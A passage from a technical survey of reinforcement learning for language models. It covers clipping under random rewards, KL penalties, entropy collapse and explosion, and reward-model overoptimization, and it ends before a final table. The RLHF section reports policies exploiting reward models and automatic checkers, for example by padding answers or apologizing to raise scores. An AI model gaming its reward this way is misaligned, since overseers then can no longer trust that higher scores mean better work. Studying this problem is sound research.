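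They also calculate that clipping was too weak to guide learning. It affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and the unclipped part of the training objective was at least 17 times as large as the correction from the upper limit. This difference in size doesn't settle the question, because the unclipped part has a random direction. By the earlier random-walk estimate, a steady push 1/17 as strong as this noise would overtake it after about 17², or 290, updates. The actual push could be much weaker, since 17 is only a lower bound on the ratio. The improvement in runs without clipping is therefore stronger evidence against the clipping explanation than this calculation is.

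Removing clipping also risked making training unstable. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model, improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 unclipped steps, but around step 150 its gradients exploded and its accuracy dropped sharply.

### Entropy under random pushes

Chen and colleagues agree with Park and colleagues that clipping lowers entropy under random rewards. In their runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it.

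Random rewards can produce this rise even though they should push entropy up as often as down, because equal pushes in opposite directions can change entropy by different amounts. Suppose a policy chooses one of two options 98% of the time, which gives it an entropy of 0.098. Raising the logit of that choice by 1 lowers entropy to 0.044, while lowering it by 1 raises entropy to 0.206. The average of the two is 0.125, so random pushes increase entropy on average. From an even split, however, a push of the same size in either direction lowers entropy from 0.693 to 0.582.

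For two options with probabilities β and 1 − β (this β has nothing to do with the KL coefficient), Chen and colleagues show that the direction depends on the sign of

Φ = 1 + (1 − 2β) · log(β / (1 − β)).

When β is between 0.176 and 0.824, Φ is positive and random rewards lower entropy on average, while outside that range they raise it. Chen and colleagues checked whether this could explain the rise in entropy in their unclipped runs by sampling 64 answers to each of 500 training questions. The estimated Φ was negative for 358 of the questions.

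The size of the effect depends on the update rule. The paper's analysis divides each sampled token's advantage by the token's probability, so the advantage of a token with 2% probability is multiplied by 50. A plain policy gradient omits this division. In the one-logit model used earlier, it gives the same thresholds, 0.176 and 0.824, but multiplies the entropy change by (β(1 − β))². This factor is 1/16 at an even split and about 1/2,600 at 98%. Without clipping, a plain gradient would therefore raise the entropy of a nearly deterministic policy very slowly, although Adam may enlarge the steps.

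The two teams disagree about whether lower entropy improves accuracy. Park and colleagues suggest that random rewards mainly reduce entropy, and that this changes how the model reasons. Chen and colleagues find no direct link between entropy and accuracy. Accuracy improved in some of their runs while entropy rose. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder AIME problems with clipping, entropy fell and accuracy fluctuated without much improvement. Lower entropy concentrates the model on its most likely answer, which helps only if that answer is usually right.

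### Why the starting model matters

Chen and colleagues think that the strength of the starting model determines whether it benefits from random rewards. R1-Distill-Llama-8B and the 32-billion-parameter QwQ improved under random rewards even when trained on AIME problems, while the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained little from easier ones. They also take the Llama result as evidence against contamination, but this is hard to accept fully because they acknowledge that the model's base and its teacher both show contamination on MATH-500.

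To explain the pattern, they calculate how much credit correct answers lose when rewards are random. In a group of G answers with c correct, the expected loss is c(G − c)/G, which shrinks as c approaches G. Correct answers would have received exactly this much credit from a perfect scorer, so their expected credit under random rewards is zero for strong and weak models alike. The formula helps explain why strong models fluctuate less, but not why they improve.

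Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested the role of the model more directly by training two checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B on the same stored answers to synthetic school arithmetic problems, with the same random rewards. One checkpoint came from the end of initial training on general text, and the other from shortly afterwards, when the developers had begun adding selected, task-focused data. They did 16 training runs of 500 updates each.

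| Source of the answers | Average gain, earlier checkpoint | Average gain, later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | +0.6 points | +4.5 points |
| Later checkpoint | +2.9 points | +13.7 points |

The later checkpoint gained more from either set of answers, so the number of wrong answers that happened to earn a reward cannot explain the difference. In one run, it rose from 13.5% to 80.0% after training on answers written by the weaker checkpoint. Leaked test answers were probably not the cause either, because the problems were synthetic.

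In another test, the researchers replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. One checkpoint's accuracy on real problems still rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. When they removed the instruction as well, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Random rewards seem to make the model use an ability it already has, and the prompt influences which one.

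The results also varied widely. When the later checkpoint generated its own answers during training, the average gain was 26.8 points, but that gain came from four of eight runs. Across twelve checkpoints from that stage of training, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded +10 at only three.

Random movement might raise accuracy on average even without any bias, because the possible gains can be larger than the possible losses. A policy that starts at 13.5% can lose at most 13.5 points, but could gain more than 60 if it happened to start using a better method it already knew. A policy already at 98% could lose far more than the 2 points it has left to gain. Shao and colleagues report that their policies stayed at high accuracy once random rewards had brought them there, but that accuracy was roughly 70%, and the runs lasted only a few hundred steps.

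*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable scorers, describes the dispute over clipping, contamination and model strength as unresolved because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models. The explanations are also compatible, since clipping can lower entropy in every model while the effect on test scores depends on what each model had already learned and how evaluators tested it.

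### What the KL penalty pulls towards

Shao and colleagues and Chen and colleagues trained without a KL penalty, so nothing held their policies near the starting point. With a penalty of strength β, the policy for a given prompt maximizes

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y)),

where both sums run over all possible outputs and the probabilities must add up to 1. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each probability satisfies

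r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) − β − λ = 0,

where λ enforces the constraint and is the same for every output. Solving for π gives

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The optimum reweights the reference policy, favouring outputs with higher rewards, and a smaller β makes this preference stronger.

If every output earns the same reward, the exponential factor cancels and the optimum is the reference policy. The same is true if a coin toss decides each reward, because every output then has the same average reward. A KL penalty should therefore keep the policy moving around the reference instead of drifting freely. But it doesn't remove the bias that clipping introduces. Park and colleagues found that entropy still fell under random rewards when they included a KL term.

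For right-or-wrong rewards, the optimal policy's odds of success are the reference policy's odds multiplied by exp(1/β). Suppose the reference policy solves a prompt half the time and β is 0.2. The odds rise from 1 to 1 to about 148 to 1, a solve rate of 99.3%. At that rate, about 5% of groups of eight samples contain at least one failure.

Suppose training has pushed the policy above 99.3%. Most groups now contain only right answers, so the penalty dominates and pulls the policy back towards the reference. Failures become more common, and the reward starts to push in the other direction. The policy settles where the two pushes balance on average. The penalty thus prevents complete saturation by preserving some failures. How many it preserves depends strongly on β and on the reference policy:

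| Reference solve rate | Optimum, β = 0.2 | Groups of 8 with a failure | Optimum, β = 0.1 | Groups of 8 with a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94.3% | 38% | 99.96% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 99.3% | 5% | 99.995% | 0.04% |
| 90% | 99.93% | 0.6% | 99.9995% | 0.004% |

The penalty also affects traits that the reward ignores. Correct answers all earn the same reward, so the optimal policy multiplies their probabilities by the same factor and keeps the proportions they had in the reference policy. If half of the reference policy's correct answers used bullet points, half of the optimal policy's correct answers would too. The penalty therefore opposes both neutral drift and the tendency of one correct method to displace another.

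### How normalization shifts the balance

In the one-logit model, the penalty pushes the logit back by βp(1 − p) times its distance from the reference policy's logit. The reward pushes it forward by p(1 − p). The two balance when that distance is 1/β, which is 5 in the example.

GRPO changes the reward's push but not the penalty in the loss. In groups of eight, subtracting the group average multiplies the push by 7/8, which lowers the balance from 99.3% to 98.8%. If the algorithm also divides by the group's standard deviation, the push near a perfect score becomes about √7 · (1 − p), or 2.65(1 − p). The division makes the push about three times as strong, so the distance from the reference also triples, from 4.4 to 13.2. At the new balance, about one answer in 550,000 is wrong.

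Larger groups shift the balance further toward the reward. In the limit of very large groups, with β at 0.2, normalization makes the reward's push stronger than the penalty at every solve rate, so the policy keeps approaching a 100% solve rate. Adding normalization without raising β therefore weakens the penalty in effect.

These figures assume the exact gradient of the KL divergence, but GRPO's usual KL term behaves differently. Averaged over the policy's own samples in the two-outcome model, its weight of β(π_ref/π − 1) pushes the logit by β(p_ref − p), where p_ref is the reference solve rate. Unlike the exact penalty, this push doesn't fade as p approaches 1. The balance is therefore at a much lower solve rate:

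| Penalty, β = 0.2, groups of 8 | Without division | With division |
|---|---|---|
| Exact KL gradient | 98.8% | 99.9998% |
| GRPO's usual KL term | about 90% | about 96% |

Above this balance, GRPO can make a wrong answer more likely. At a solve rate of 98%, the KL penalty gives a wrong answer a weight of 0.2 × (0.5/0.02 − 1), or +4.8, which is larger than the −2.65 from its normalized advantage. In a language model, GRPO computes the ratio separately for each token, so the weight on a whole answer would be less extreme.

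When the KL penalty is part of the reward, as in RLHF with PPO, each output's score is r − β log(π/π_ref), and normalization applies to the whole score. If all the outputs have the same r, dividing by the standard deviation cancels β, as it cancelled the size of the brevity bonus. A penalty with β = 0.001 then pulls the policy back as strongly as one with β = 0.1. Once one of the outputs fails, the much larger difference in r determines the standard deviation, and the penalty becomes small again.

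Adam has a similar effect when the penalty is in the loss. Because Adam rescales updates, β has little influence on how fast the policy returns towards the reference once every prompt in a series of batches is saturated. But β still affects how far the policy goes before failures stop it.

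## Entropy collapse and entropy explosion

Random rewards usually change a policy's entropy slowly, while a reward that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones tends to lower it much faster, often to nearly zero. Researchers call this drop *entropy collapse*. In other runs, entropy rises until the outputs degrade, which they call *entropy explosion*. Collapse can end a run's progress early, because a policy that always gives the same answer always earns the same reward, even if the answer is wrong.

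### Why an informative reward lowers entropy

At each position in a text, the policy gives every token a logit z, which determines the token's probability π. The entropy at that position is H = −Σ π log π, and it changes with a token's logit at the rate

∂H/∂z = −π · (log π + H).

H is the average of −log π, so the bracket is positive for tokens whose log-probability is above average. If a training step changes the logits by Δz, adding up these effects gives

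ΔH ≈ −Cov(log π, Δz).

Entropy therefore falls when a step mainly raises the logits of tokens that were already likely. Under natural policy gradient, a method that corrects for how strongly each parameter affects the output distribution, each logit moves in proportion to the token's advantage A. With step size η, this gives

ΔH ≈ −η · Cov(log π, A).

An ordinary policy gradient also multiplies each advantage by the token's probability. *CE-GPPO* (2025) derives that version step by step, assuming the advantages average to zero.

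Suppose a policy chooses one of two options 80% of the time. If that option is right, its advantage is +0.2 and the other's is −0.8. The covariance between log-probability and advantage is then +0.22, so entropy falls. If the other option is right, the covariance is −0.22 and entropy rises. An informative reward therefore lowers entropy when the policy already favours the right answer, which is common because base models often do. At a solve rate of 98% the covariance is only 0.08, and it is zero once every output earns the same reward. It also averages zero when rewards are random, so any systematic change in entropy then comes from clipping and the second-order effects described earlier.

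*AEM* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) derives the same rule for whole responses. A response changes entropy by its advantage times how much more surprising it was than average.

These derivations assume that the logits at each position can be adjusted separately. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) points out that this is false even for a simple neural network. The formula still works fairly well in practice. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO without clipping and found that the covariance closely followed the fall in entropy. The covariance stayed positive throughout the run and was larger on easy problems than on hard ones.

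### The fitted relation between entropy and accuracy

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeekMath families, on mathematics and programming problems. They used no entropy bonus or KL penalty. In runs of 2,400 gradient steps, an average of 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 steps. By step 800, these figures had reached 94% and 93%.

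Accuracy R followed a simple function of entropy H,

R = −a · exp(H) + b,

where a and b are coefficients fitted to each combination of model and data. At zero entropy the exponential equals 1, so the implied ceiling is b − a. If entropy falls from 0.5 to 0.1, accuracy rises by 0.54a, and using up the remaining entropy would add only another 0.11a.

Cui and colleagues also used the relation to predict accuracy from the first 36 steps of runs on Qwen2.5 models. Over the next 200 steps, their predictions had a typical error of 0.9 points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. Changing the training algorithm did not change the coefficients.

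Entropy and accuracy both change quickly at first and then level off, so a smooth curve with two adjustable coefficients could forecast accuracy from entropy even if neither caused the other. The predicted accuracy ceiling is best read as a forecast of where a given recipe will end up if nobody changes it. Cui and colleagues caution that the relation may not be universal, since researchers using other models or data from other policies had seen different patterns.

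### How collapse cuts off the signal

Suppose a policy solves a hard problem 10% of the time and otherwise makes the same mistake. About 57% of groups of eight attempts will contain a success that training can reinforce. If training on easier problems strengthens the policy's usual approach and lowers its success rate on the hard problem to 1%, only 8% of groups will contain a success, and at 0.1%, fewer than 1% will. Nearly every group then contains only the same wrong answer and provides no reward gradient. Entropy collapse, itself a result of training, can therefore exhaust the reward signal before the policy has solved the problem.

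The narrowing can compound. As *ENVS* (2026) points out, each update draws its samples from the policy that the previous update has already narrowed.

There is evidence that policies converge on wrong answers. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) compared 256 answers per question before and after training, grouping them by final answer. The answers became more alike at every difficulty level, even on questions the base model almost never solved. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) found that training on mathematics also lowered entropy on other kinds of prompts, though by less. Neither finding establishes that a more varied policy would have solved the hard questions.

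Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, proves that the size of the policy gradient is at most twice the policy's entropy, whether or not the policy has solved its task. This entropy is summed over the whole output. At 0.018 per token, a 1,000-token output has an entropy of 18, so the limit is 36, which hardly restricts the gradient. The theorem therefore guarantees a small gradient only when entire outputs are nearly deterministic.

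A policy can get stuck on a smaller reward without any sampling noise. In *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2019) trained policies to move around a five-by-five grid with a small reward in one corner and a larger one in another. Even with exact gradients, about a quarter of the random starting points led to the smaller reward, where the policy was nearly deterministic and its gradient negligible. Adding an entropy bonus and gradually removing it eliminated these failures.

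### Ways to preserve entropy

The same bonus works less well in language models. When Cui and colleagues tried it, coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, and 0.01 made entropy explode. A coefficient of 0.005 kept entropy stable but did not improve accuracy. A KL penalty towards the reference policy also stabilized entropy but lowered accuracy.

Shen attributes the difficulty to the size of the vocabulary. The policy with the highest entropy chooses evenly among all tokens, so the bonus raises the probability of a vast number of useless ones. In a simulated task with 100,000 actions, the bonus helped when 10 or 15 actions were optimal, but not when fewer were. Shen's method, AEnt, applies the bonus only among the more likely tokens and adjusts its strength during training. It outperformed the baselines on several mathematics benchmarks.

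Cui and colleagues instead target the tokens that lower entropy most. In the first step of a run on Qwen2.5-7B, the 0.02% of tokens with the highest covariance averaged 5.65, against 0.003 for all tokens. Their Clip-Cov method leaves a random selection of high-covariance tokens out of each update, and KL-Cov penalizes the highest-covariance tokens for moving away from the policy that generated the batch. The average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks were:

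| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6% | 45.8% |
| GRPO with a higher upper clipping limit | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% |
| KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% |

Choosing tokens by covariance may matter less than this suggests. Jin and colleagues instead left out a small random subset of the tokens with positive advantages. This scored 44.9% on five mathematics benchmarks, against 45.0% for Clip-Cov. Verma reports that Clip-Cov slowed collapse but did not always prevent it. One run led early in evaluations, but its responses later became very short.

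Zhao and colleagues' method enlarges the advantages of an agent's more confident responses. Early in training, when most attempts fail, this penalizes confident mistakes and raises entropy. Once most attempts succeed, it reinforces confident successes and lowers entropy. The largest gain over GRPO was 8.8 points, on the simulated household tasks of ALFWorld. If narrowing the policy late in training can help, low entropy is not harmful in itself.

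### Does low entropy cause the plateau?

Jin and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with about 20 variants of GRPO. They measured each variant's accuracy and *pass@64*, the share of problems for which at least one of 64 answers is right. The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training method | Entropy | Accuracy | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | not reported | 20.4% | 68.4% |
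| Only advantages of zero or more | 0.015 | 42.3% | 67.7% |
| Standard GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| Reduced weight on positive advantages, guided by entropy | 0.19 | 45.7% | 73.2% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.21 | 45.0% | 75.8% |
| Adaptive entropy bonus | 0.31 | 45.4% | 73.8% |
| Higher upper clipping limit | 0.54 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
| Only advantages of zero or less | 0.88 | 42.7% | 73.5% |

Entropy differed by a factor of about 60 between the lowest-entropy and highest-entropy runs, yet their accuracy was almost the same. The adaptive bonus held entropy near its value before training while accuracy more than doubled, so the policy could improve without a loss of entropy. Pass@64 was generally lower in the runs whose entropy had collapsed, but raising entropy above about 0.2 brought no further benefit. Small differences in pass@64 are not reliable, because two of the benchmarks have only 30 problems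 each. On programming and instruction-following tests, the run with the highest entropy had the lowest average pass@64, at 44.3%, compared with 55.3% before training.

In other experiments, too, entropy and accuracy did not move together. In *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025), a model learned to find the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers. Entropy dropped sharply when the reward depended only on the answer and stayed higher when the reward also covered formatting, but both policies reached similar accuracy. *ERR+* (2026) cites work by Agarwal and colleagues in which training only to minimize entropy improved reasoning. Verma, by contrast, describes a run that kept its entropy while its accuracy repeatedly rose and fell.

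Entropy collapse is therefore a poor general explanation for a plateau in accuracy, but it remains a plausible cause when the policy has stopped finding rare successes on problems it hasn't yet solved.

Researchers also disagree about which outputs lower entropy. *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025) attributes the early fall mainly to wrong answers, while Jin and colleagues attribute collapse to positive advantages. The covariance formula allows both, since entropy falls when training rewards likely tokens and when it penalizes unlikely ones. Jin and colleagues have the stronger evidence because they changed the training itself, as the second and last rows of the table show. But training on only positive or only negative advantages also makes the net advantage strongly positive or negative, and Decugis and colleagues link this to the same changes in entropy through Adam.

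### When the sampler differs from the policy

A mismatch between the program that generates text and the program that trains the policy can also make entropy collapse or explode. Text generation programs often use *truncated sampling*, which discards unlikely tokens and chooses among the rest. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. If the training program calculates gradients from the full distribution, the outputs come from a slightly different policy than the one it is updating.

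Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026), in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, work out what follows. With exact sampling, adding a constant c to every advantage has no average effect on the gradient, for the same reason that a baseline has none. With a different sampler μ, the constant moves the logits on average by

η · c · (μ − π).

Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, and the sampler discards the third. It then picks the first token about 78% of the time and the second about 22%. A constant positive reward raises the first token's logit most and lowers the third's, which concentrates the policy. A constant negative reward reverses these changes and spreads the policy out.

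Wang and colleagues prove that, to first order, a positive constant lowers entropy and a negative one raises it for any sampler that favours likely tokens more than the policy does, such as top-k, top-p or a temperature below 1. For temperatures above 1, which flatten the distribution, the signs reverse. *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026) proves that, under REINFORCE, high-temperature sampling raises entropy and low-temperature sampling lowers it. This matches the sign law when rewards are positive on average.

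In GRPO the advantages of a group add up to zero, but when every token has the same weight, as in Dr. GRPO, long answers count more. The effective constant is then the net advantage per token,

N = Σ L_i A_i / Σ L_i,

where L_i is the length of answer i.

The sign of N can depend on what developers do with answers that reach the length limit. *Failing* such an answer gives it a reward of zero and includes it in the update. *Masking* it also counts a zero towards the group's average but leaves the answer out of the update. Take seven right answers of 1,000 tokens and one that reaches a limit of 2,000. Failing gives

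N = (7 × 1,000 × 0.125 − 2,000 × 0.875) / 9,000 ≈ −0.10.

Masking the eighth answer removes the only negative advantage, so N becomes +0.125. Under truncated sampling, marking that answer as a failure therefore raises entropy, while masking it lowers entropy. The policy still changes after masking, even though the seven remaining answers are all correct and their rewards give no reason to prefer one over another.

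Wang and colleagues confirmed this on Qwen3.5-2B, sampling with top-k 20 and top-p 0.95. With masking, N was about +0.30 and entropy fell, while with failing, N was about −0.08 and entropy rose. Exact sampling removed almost all of the difference, and a temperature of 1.2 reversed it. Under exact sampling, they detected no effect of N over 15 steps. Decugis and colleagues' account of Adam predicts one, but it might be too small to see in so short a run.

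Setting N to zero doesn't remove the whole drift. In these runs, failed answers passed through text where the policy was less confident and truncation discarded more probability. Their negative advantages pushed the policy away from the sampler, which increased the discarded probability and strengthened the next push. A pull towards the sampler instead weakens as the two distributions come together. This is why explosions accelerate while the opposite drift slows down, as the 100-step runs show:

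| 2B run | Entropy | Accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated, failing | Above 0.5 by step 17 | 45.8% at the start, 28.1% at step 25, 0% at step 50 |
| Truncated, failing, N = 0 | Above 0.5 by step 35, later 4.5 to 7.3 | 55.7% at step 25, 23.0% at step 50 |
| Truncated, failing, drift cancelled at every step | 0.14 to 0.20 at the end | 70.4% at step 100 |
| Truncated, learner renormalized | No explosion | 69.2% at step 100 |
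| Exact, failing, N = 0 | Never above its starting level | 68% to 71% |

With masking, entropy fell to 0.07 by step 100. Renormalizing the learner means calculating its probabilities over only the tokens the sampler kept, so that the two distributions match.

Wang and colleagues continued an uncorrected run of a 9-billion-parameter model from step 20 for ten more steps, with failing and a penalty on long answers. Held-out accuracy fell from 78.7% to 75.3% without a correction, but rose to 83.5% with N set to zero and to 84.2% with renormalizing. Under exact sampling, setting N to zero made almost no difference. Part of both gains may be recovery from damage done in the first 20 steps. The gain from setting N to zero might also not last, since doing so only delayed the explosion in the smaller model.

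Standard safeguards don't solve the problem. Token-level importance ratios, which reweight each token for the difference between sampler and policy, removed only 2% of the difference between masking and failing. Taking four clipped updates per batch made that difference seven times as large. Among 55 frameworks, reports and recipes that disclosed their sampler, Wang and colleagues found seven that trained with an uncorrected mismatch.

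### Token entropy and the variety of answers

Token entropy measures uncertainty about the next token, not variety among solutions. A policy might vary its wording at every step and still always reach the same answer. If a 1,000-token answer is fixed except for one 50/50 choice between two methods, that choice adds only 0.0007 nats to the average token entropy.

Average entropy can also hide opposite changes at different positions. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025), training mostly changed the entropy of tokens that started with high entropy, and tended to raise it, while tokens that started with low entropy changed little.

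*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) measured token entropy alongside the entropy of final answers over 32 attempts per question. During the long reinforcement learning run that produced ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52, answer entropy fell from 1.30 to 0.66, and accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.4%. A 32-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. Some of the fall in answer entropy is desirable, since a policy that is always right gives only one final answer per question, however many methods it uses.

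Pass@k, the probability of at least one success in k attempts, is a better test of whether the policy can no longer find some solutions. On a set of leg-counting puzzles, ProRL solved 28% in one attempt, while its base model solved 4%. With 1,024 attempts, the base model reached 40% and ProRL 30%. On hard graph-colouring problems, ProRL scored 96% in one attempt, against 12% for the base model, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On those problems, training made the policy much more reliable at finding solutions that the base model could already find.

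Across all benchmarks, a later version of ProRL solved 48 questions that the base model had missed and missed 175 that the base model had solved. Rare successes vary by chance, but chance alone should produce similar numbers of gains and losses.

The losses can also grow as training continues. Wu and colleagues followed a 1.5-billion-parameter model through 300 steps of DAPO, a variant of GRPO with a higher upper clipping limit. On the OlympiadBench competition problems, pass@256 fell from 88.0% to 79.7%. Compared with the starting model, the policy had gained 13 questions and lost 22 by step 30, and had gained 5 and lost 61 by step 300. On two other benchmarks, coverage rose above its starting level partway through training but ended below it.

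Reinforcement learning was at least partly responsible. In a separate comparison on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the same data, supervised training maintained or raised pass@256 on all six benchmarks, while DAPO lowered it on four.

When pass@k allows thousands of attempts, a policy may reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and even a rare scoring error can make a wrong answer count as a success. Pass@k also doesn't measure how many different methods a policy uses to solve the same problem. But it can show when extra entropy isn't useful. In Decugis and colleagues' programming runs, giving failures more weight raised entropy without raising pass@100.

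## Decline of true quality late in RLHF

When entropy collapses, a policy may stop improving because it no longer finds better answers to reinforce. In RLHF, a policy can also get worse while its reward keeps rising. The reward model learned people's preferences from comparisons of a limited set of answers, so its scores become a less reliable guide to quality as training moves the policy towards answers unlike those.

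If longer answers are better throughout the comparison data, the reward model learns to score length highly, and the policy then lengthens its answers well past the point where this helps. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to score answers containing apologies highly. The policy kept exploiting this, and the run collapsed. In *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Lambert considers verifiable rewards much less prone to overoptimization, although policies find exploits in automatic checkers too.

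### A strong gradient in the wrong direction

Write the proxy score of an output as U = V + X, where V is its true quality and X is the reward model's error. Under the simple update rule used earlier for traits, the average of any property changes by the step size η times its covariance with the score. This gives

change in proxy score = η · Var(U)

change in true quality = η · (Var(V) + Cov(X, V)).

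The proxy score rises whenever the policy's outputs receive different scores. True quality falls if its covariance with the proxy's error is negative and larger in magnitude than the variance of true quality.

Suppose that early in training, quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the reward model's error has an independent standard deviation of 0.5. Each step then raises the proxy score by 1.25η and true quality by η. Later, most answers are good, so the standard deviation of quality has fallen to 0.5. The answers are also less familiar to the reward model, so the standard deviation of its error has grown to 1, and the error's correlation with quality is −0.6. Each step now raises the proxy score by 0.65η but lowers true quality by 0.05η. The gradient is still about half its original strength, so this decline occurs before saturation, where Var(U) would be close to zero.

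An imperfect proxy doesn't have to cause a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that adds the same constant to every true score and so still ranks outputs perfectly. Independent random error is also fairly harmless on average, because Cov(X, V) is then zero and quality keeps rising, though more slowly than the proxy score.

### The overoptimization curve

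Measuring the decline requires a measure of true quality, and human ratings are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This *gold* model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the labels. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 policy against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores. Some experiments used PPO without a KL penalty, and others used *best-of-n* sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

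Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. In the PPO runs, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where α and β are fitted coefficients. (This β is not the strength of a KL penalty.) The slope is α − β log d − β, so the gold score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where it equals βd.

Taking α = 0.5 and β = 0.2 as an illustration, the peak is at d = exp(1.5), or 4.5:

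| KL from the starting policy | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 0.90 (peak) |
| 64 | 8 | 0.67 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0 |
| 200 | 14.1 | −0.42 |

Scores are in standard deviations, with the starting policy at zero. The proxy score rises throughout. In Gao and colleagues' runs, α hardly depended on the size of the proxy reward model, while β was smaller for larger models. In the example, lowering β from 0.2 to 0.15 would move the peak from a KL of 20 to 106 and raise the true score there from 0.90 to 1.55.

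Gao and colleagues separate two effects of reward-model error. If the error is independent, normally distributed noise, each additional point of proxy score brings, on average, Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(X)) points of gold score, where V is the gold score and X is the noise. With variances of 1 and 0.25, that is 0.8 points. This shortfall makes the proxy overstate the gold score but never makes the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the policy leaving the reward model's training data.

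A KL penalty did not raise the gold score at a given KL distance from the initial policy, so it worked much like early stopping. KL distance is also an imperfect measure of how much training has optimized the proxy. PPO needed a much larger KL distance than best-of-n for a similar gain, and changes to the policy that affect neither score still increase KL distance.

The gold model is also an imperfect judge. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The proxy selected a sponge from 10 samples, a tornado from 100, and a pothole from 30,000. The tornado had a higher proxy score than the sponge but a much lower gold score. The gold model scored the pothole slightly higher than the sponge, which is the riddle's usual answer. The curves therefore measure disagreement with one particular model, and they don't show any errors that the proxy and gold models share.

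### Newer models and other methods

The same curve appears in methods that don't use a separate reward model, such as Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula also fits win rates for DPO and related methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline.

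Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-and-proxy design with current models. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score each proxy reached with best-of-n sampling. For the smallest proxy, this peak grew in line with √(log M), which explained 99.2% of its variance. Log M fitted almost as well, while √M and M fitted much worse.

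They also prove that, in a simplified model with normally distributed true rewards, the gain can't exceed

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of true rewards, K is the allowed KL divergence and p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1, then 600 comparisons support a KL of about 7, and 300,000 support about 13. Beyond that, moving further from the starting policy can't increase the maximum gain. Five hundred times as much data raises this maximum by only 37%, although the increase is larger for smaller p. Aouad and colleagues did not train a policy with reinforcement learning, which spends KL less efficiently, so these budgets don't transfer directly to PPO or GRPO.

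Collecting new comparisons of the current policy's outputs should help more than adding to the old ones. Gao and colleagues calculate that training in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, would add βd log k to the final gold score if the coefficients stayed the same. In practice, retraining the reward model slows overoptimization, but the gains shrink with each round, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

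A reward model that scores better on a fixed test can be worse for training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared language models that judge answers directly with ones that reason first. The reasoning judges did better on fixed tests, but policies trained with the direct judges reached a higher peak quality in seven of eight matched comparisons. Quality was again measured by a larger model.

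### Five epochs with and without a drift controller

In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) tracked the decline over five epochs, or passes through the training prompts. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a variant of GRPO whose reward model compares answers along three learned dimensions instead of giving a single score. The method normalizes the advantages on each dimension separately before adding them, so that no dimension dominates merely because its numbers are larger.

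A controller tracks each dimension's share of the variance in scores. It measures drift as the KL divergence of the current shares from those at the start of training. If three dimensions began with equal shares and one grew to 65% while the other two fell to 17.5% each, drift would be 0.21. When drift exceeds 0.20, the controller reduces the weight of dimensions whose share has grown and strengthens the KL penalty.

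The table gives win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for the judge's preference for long answers:

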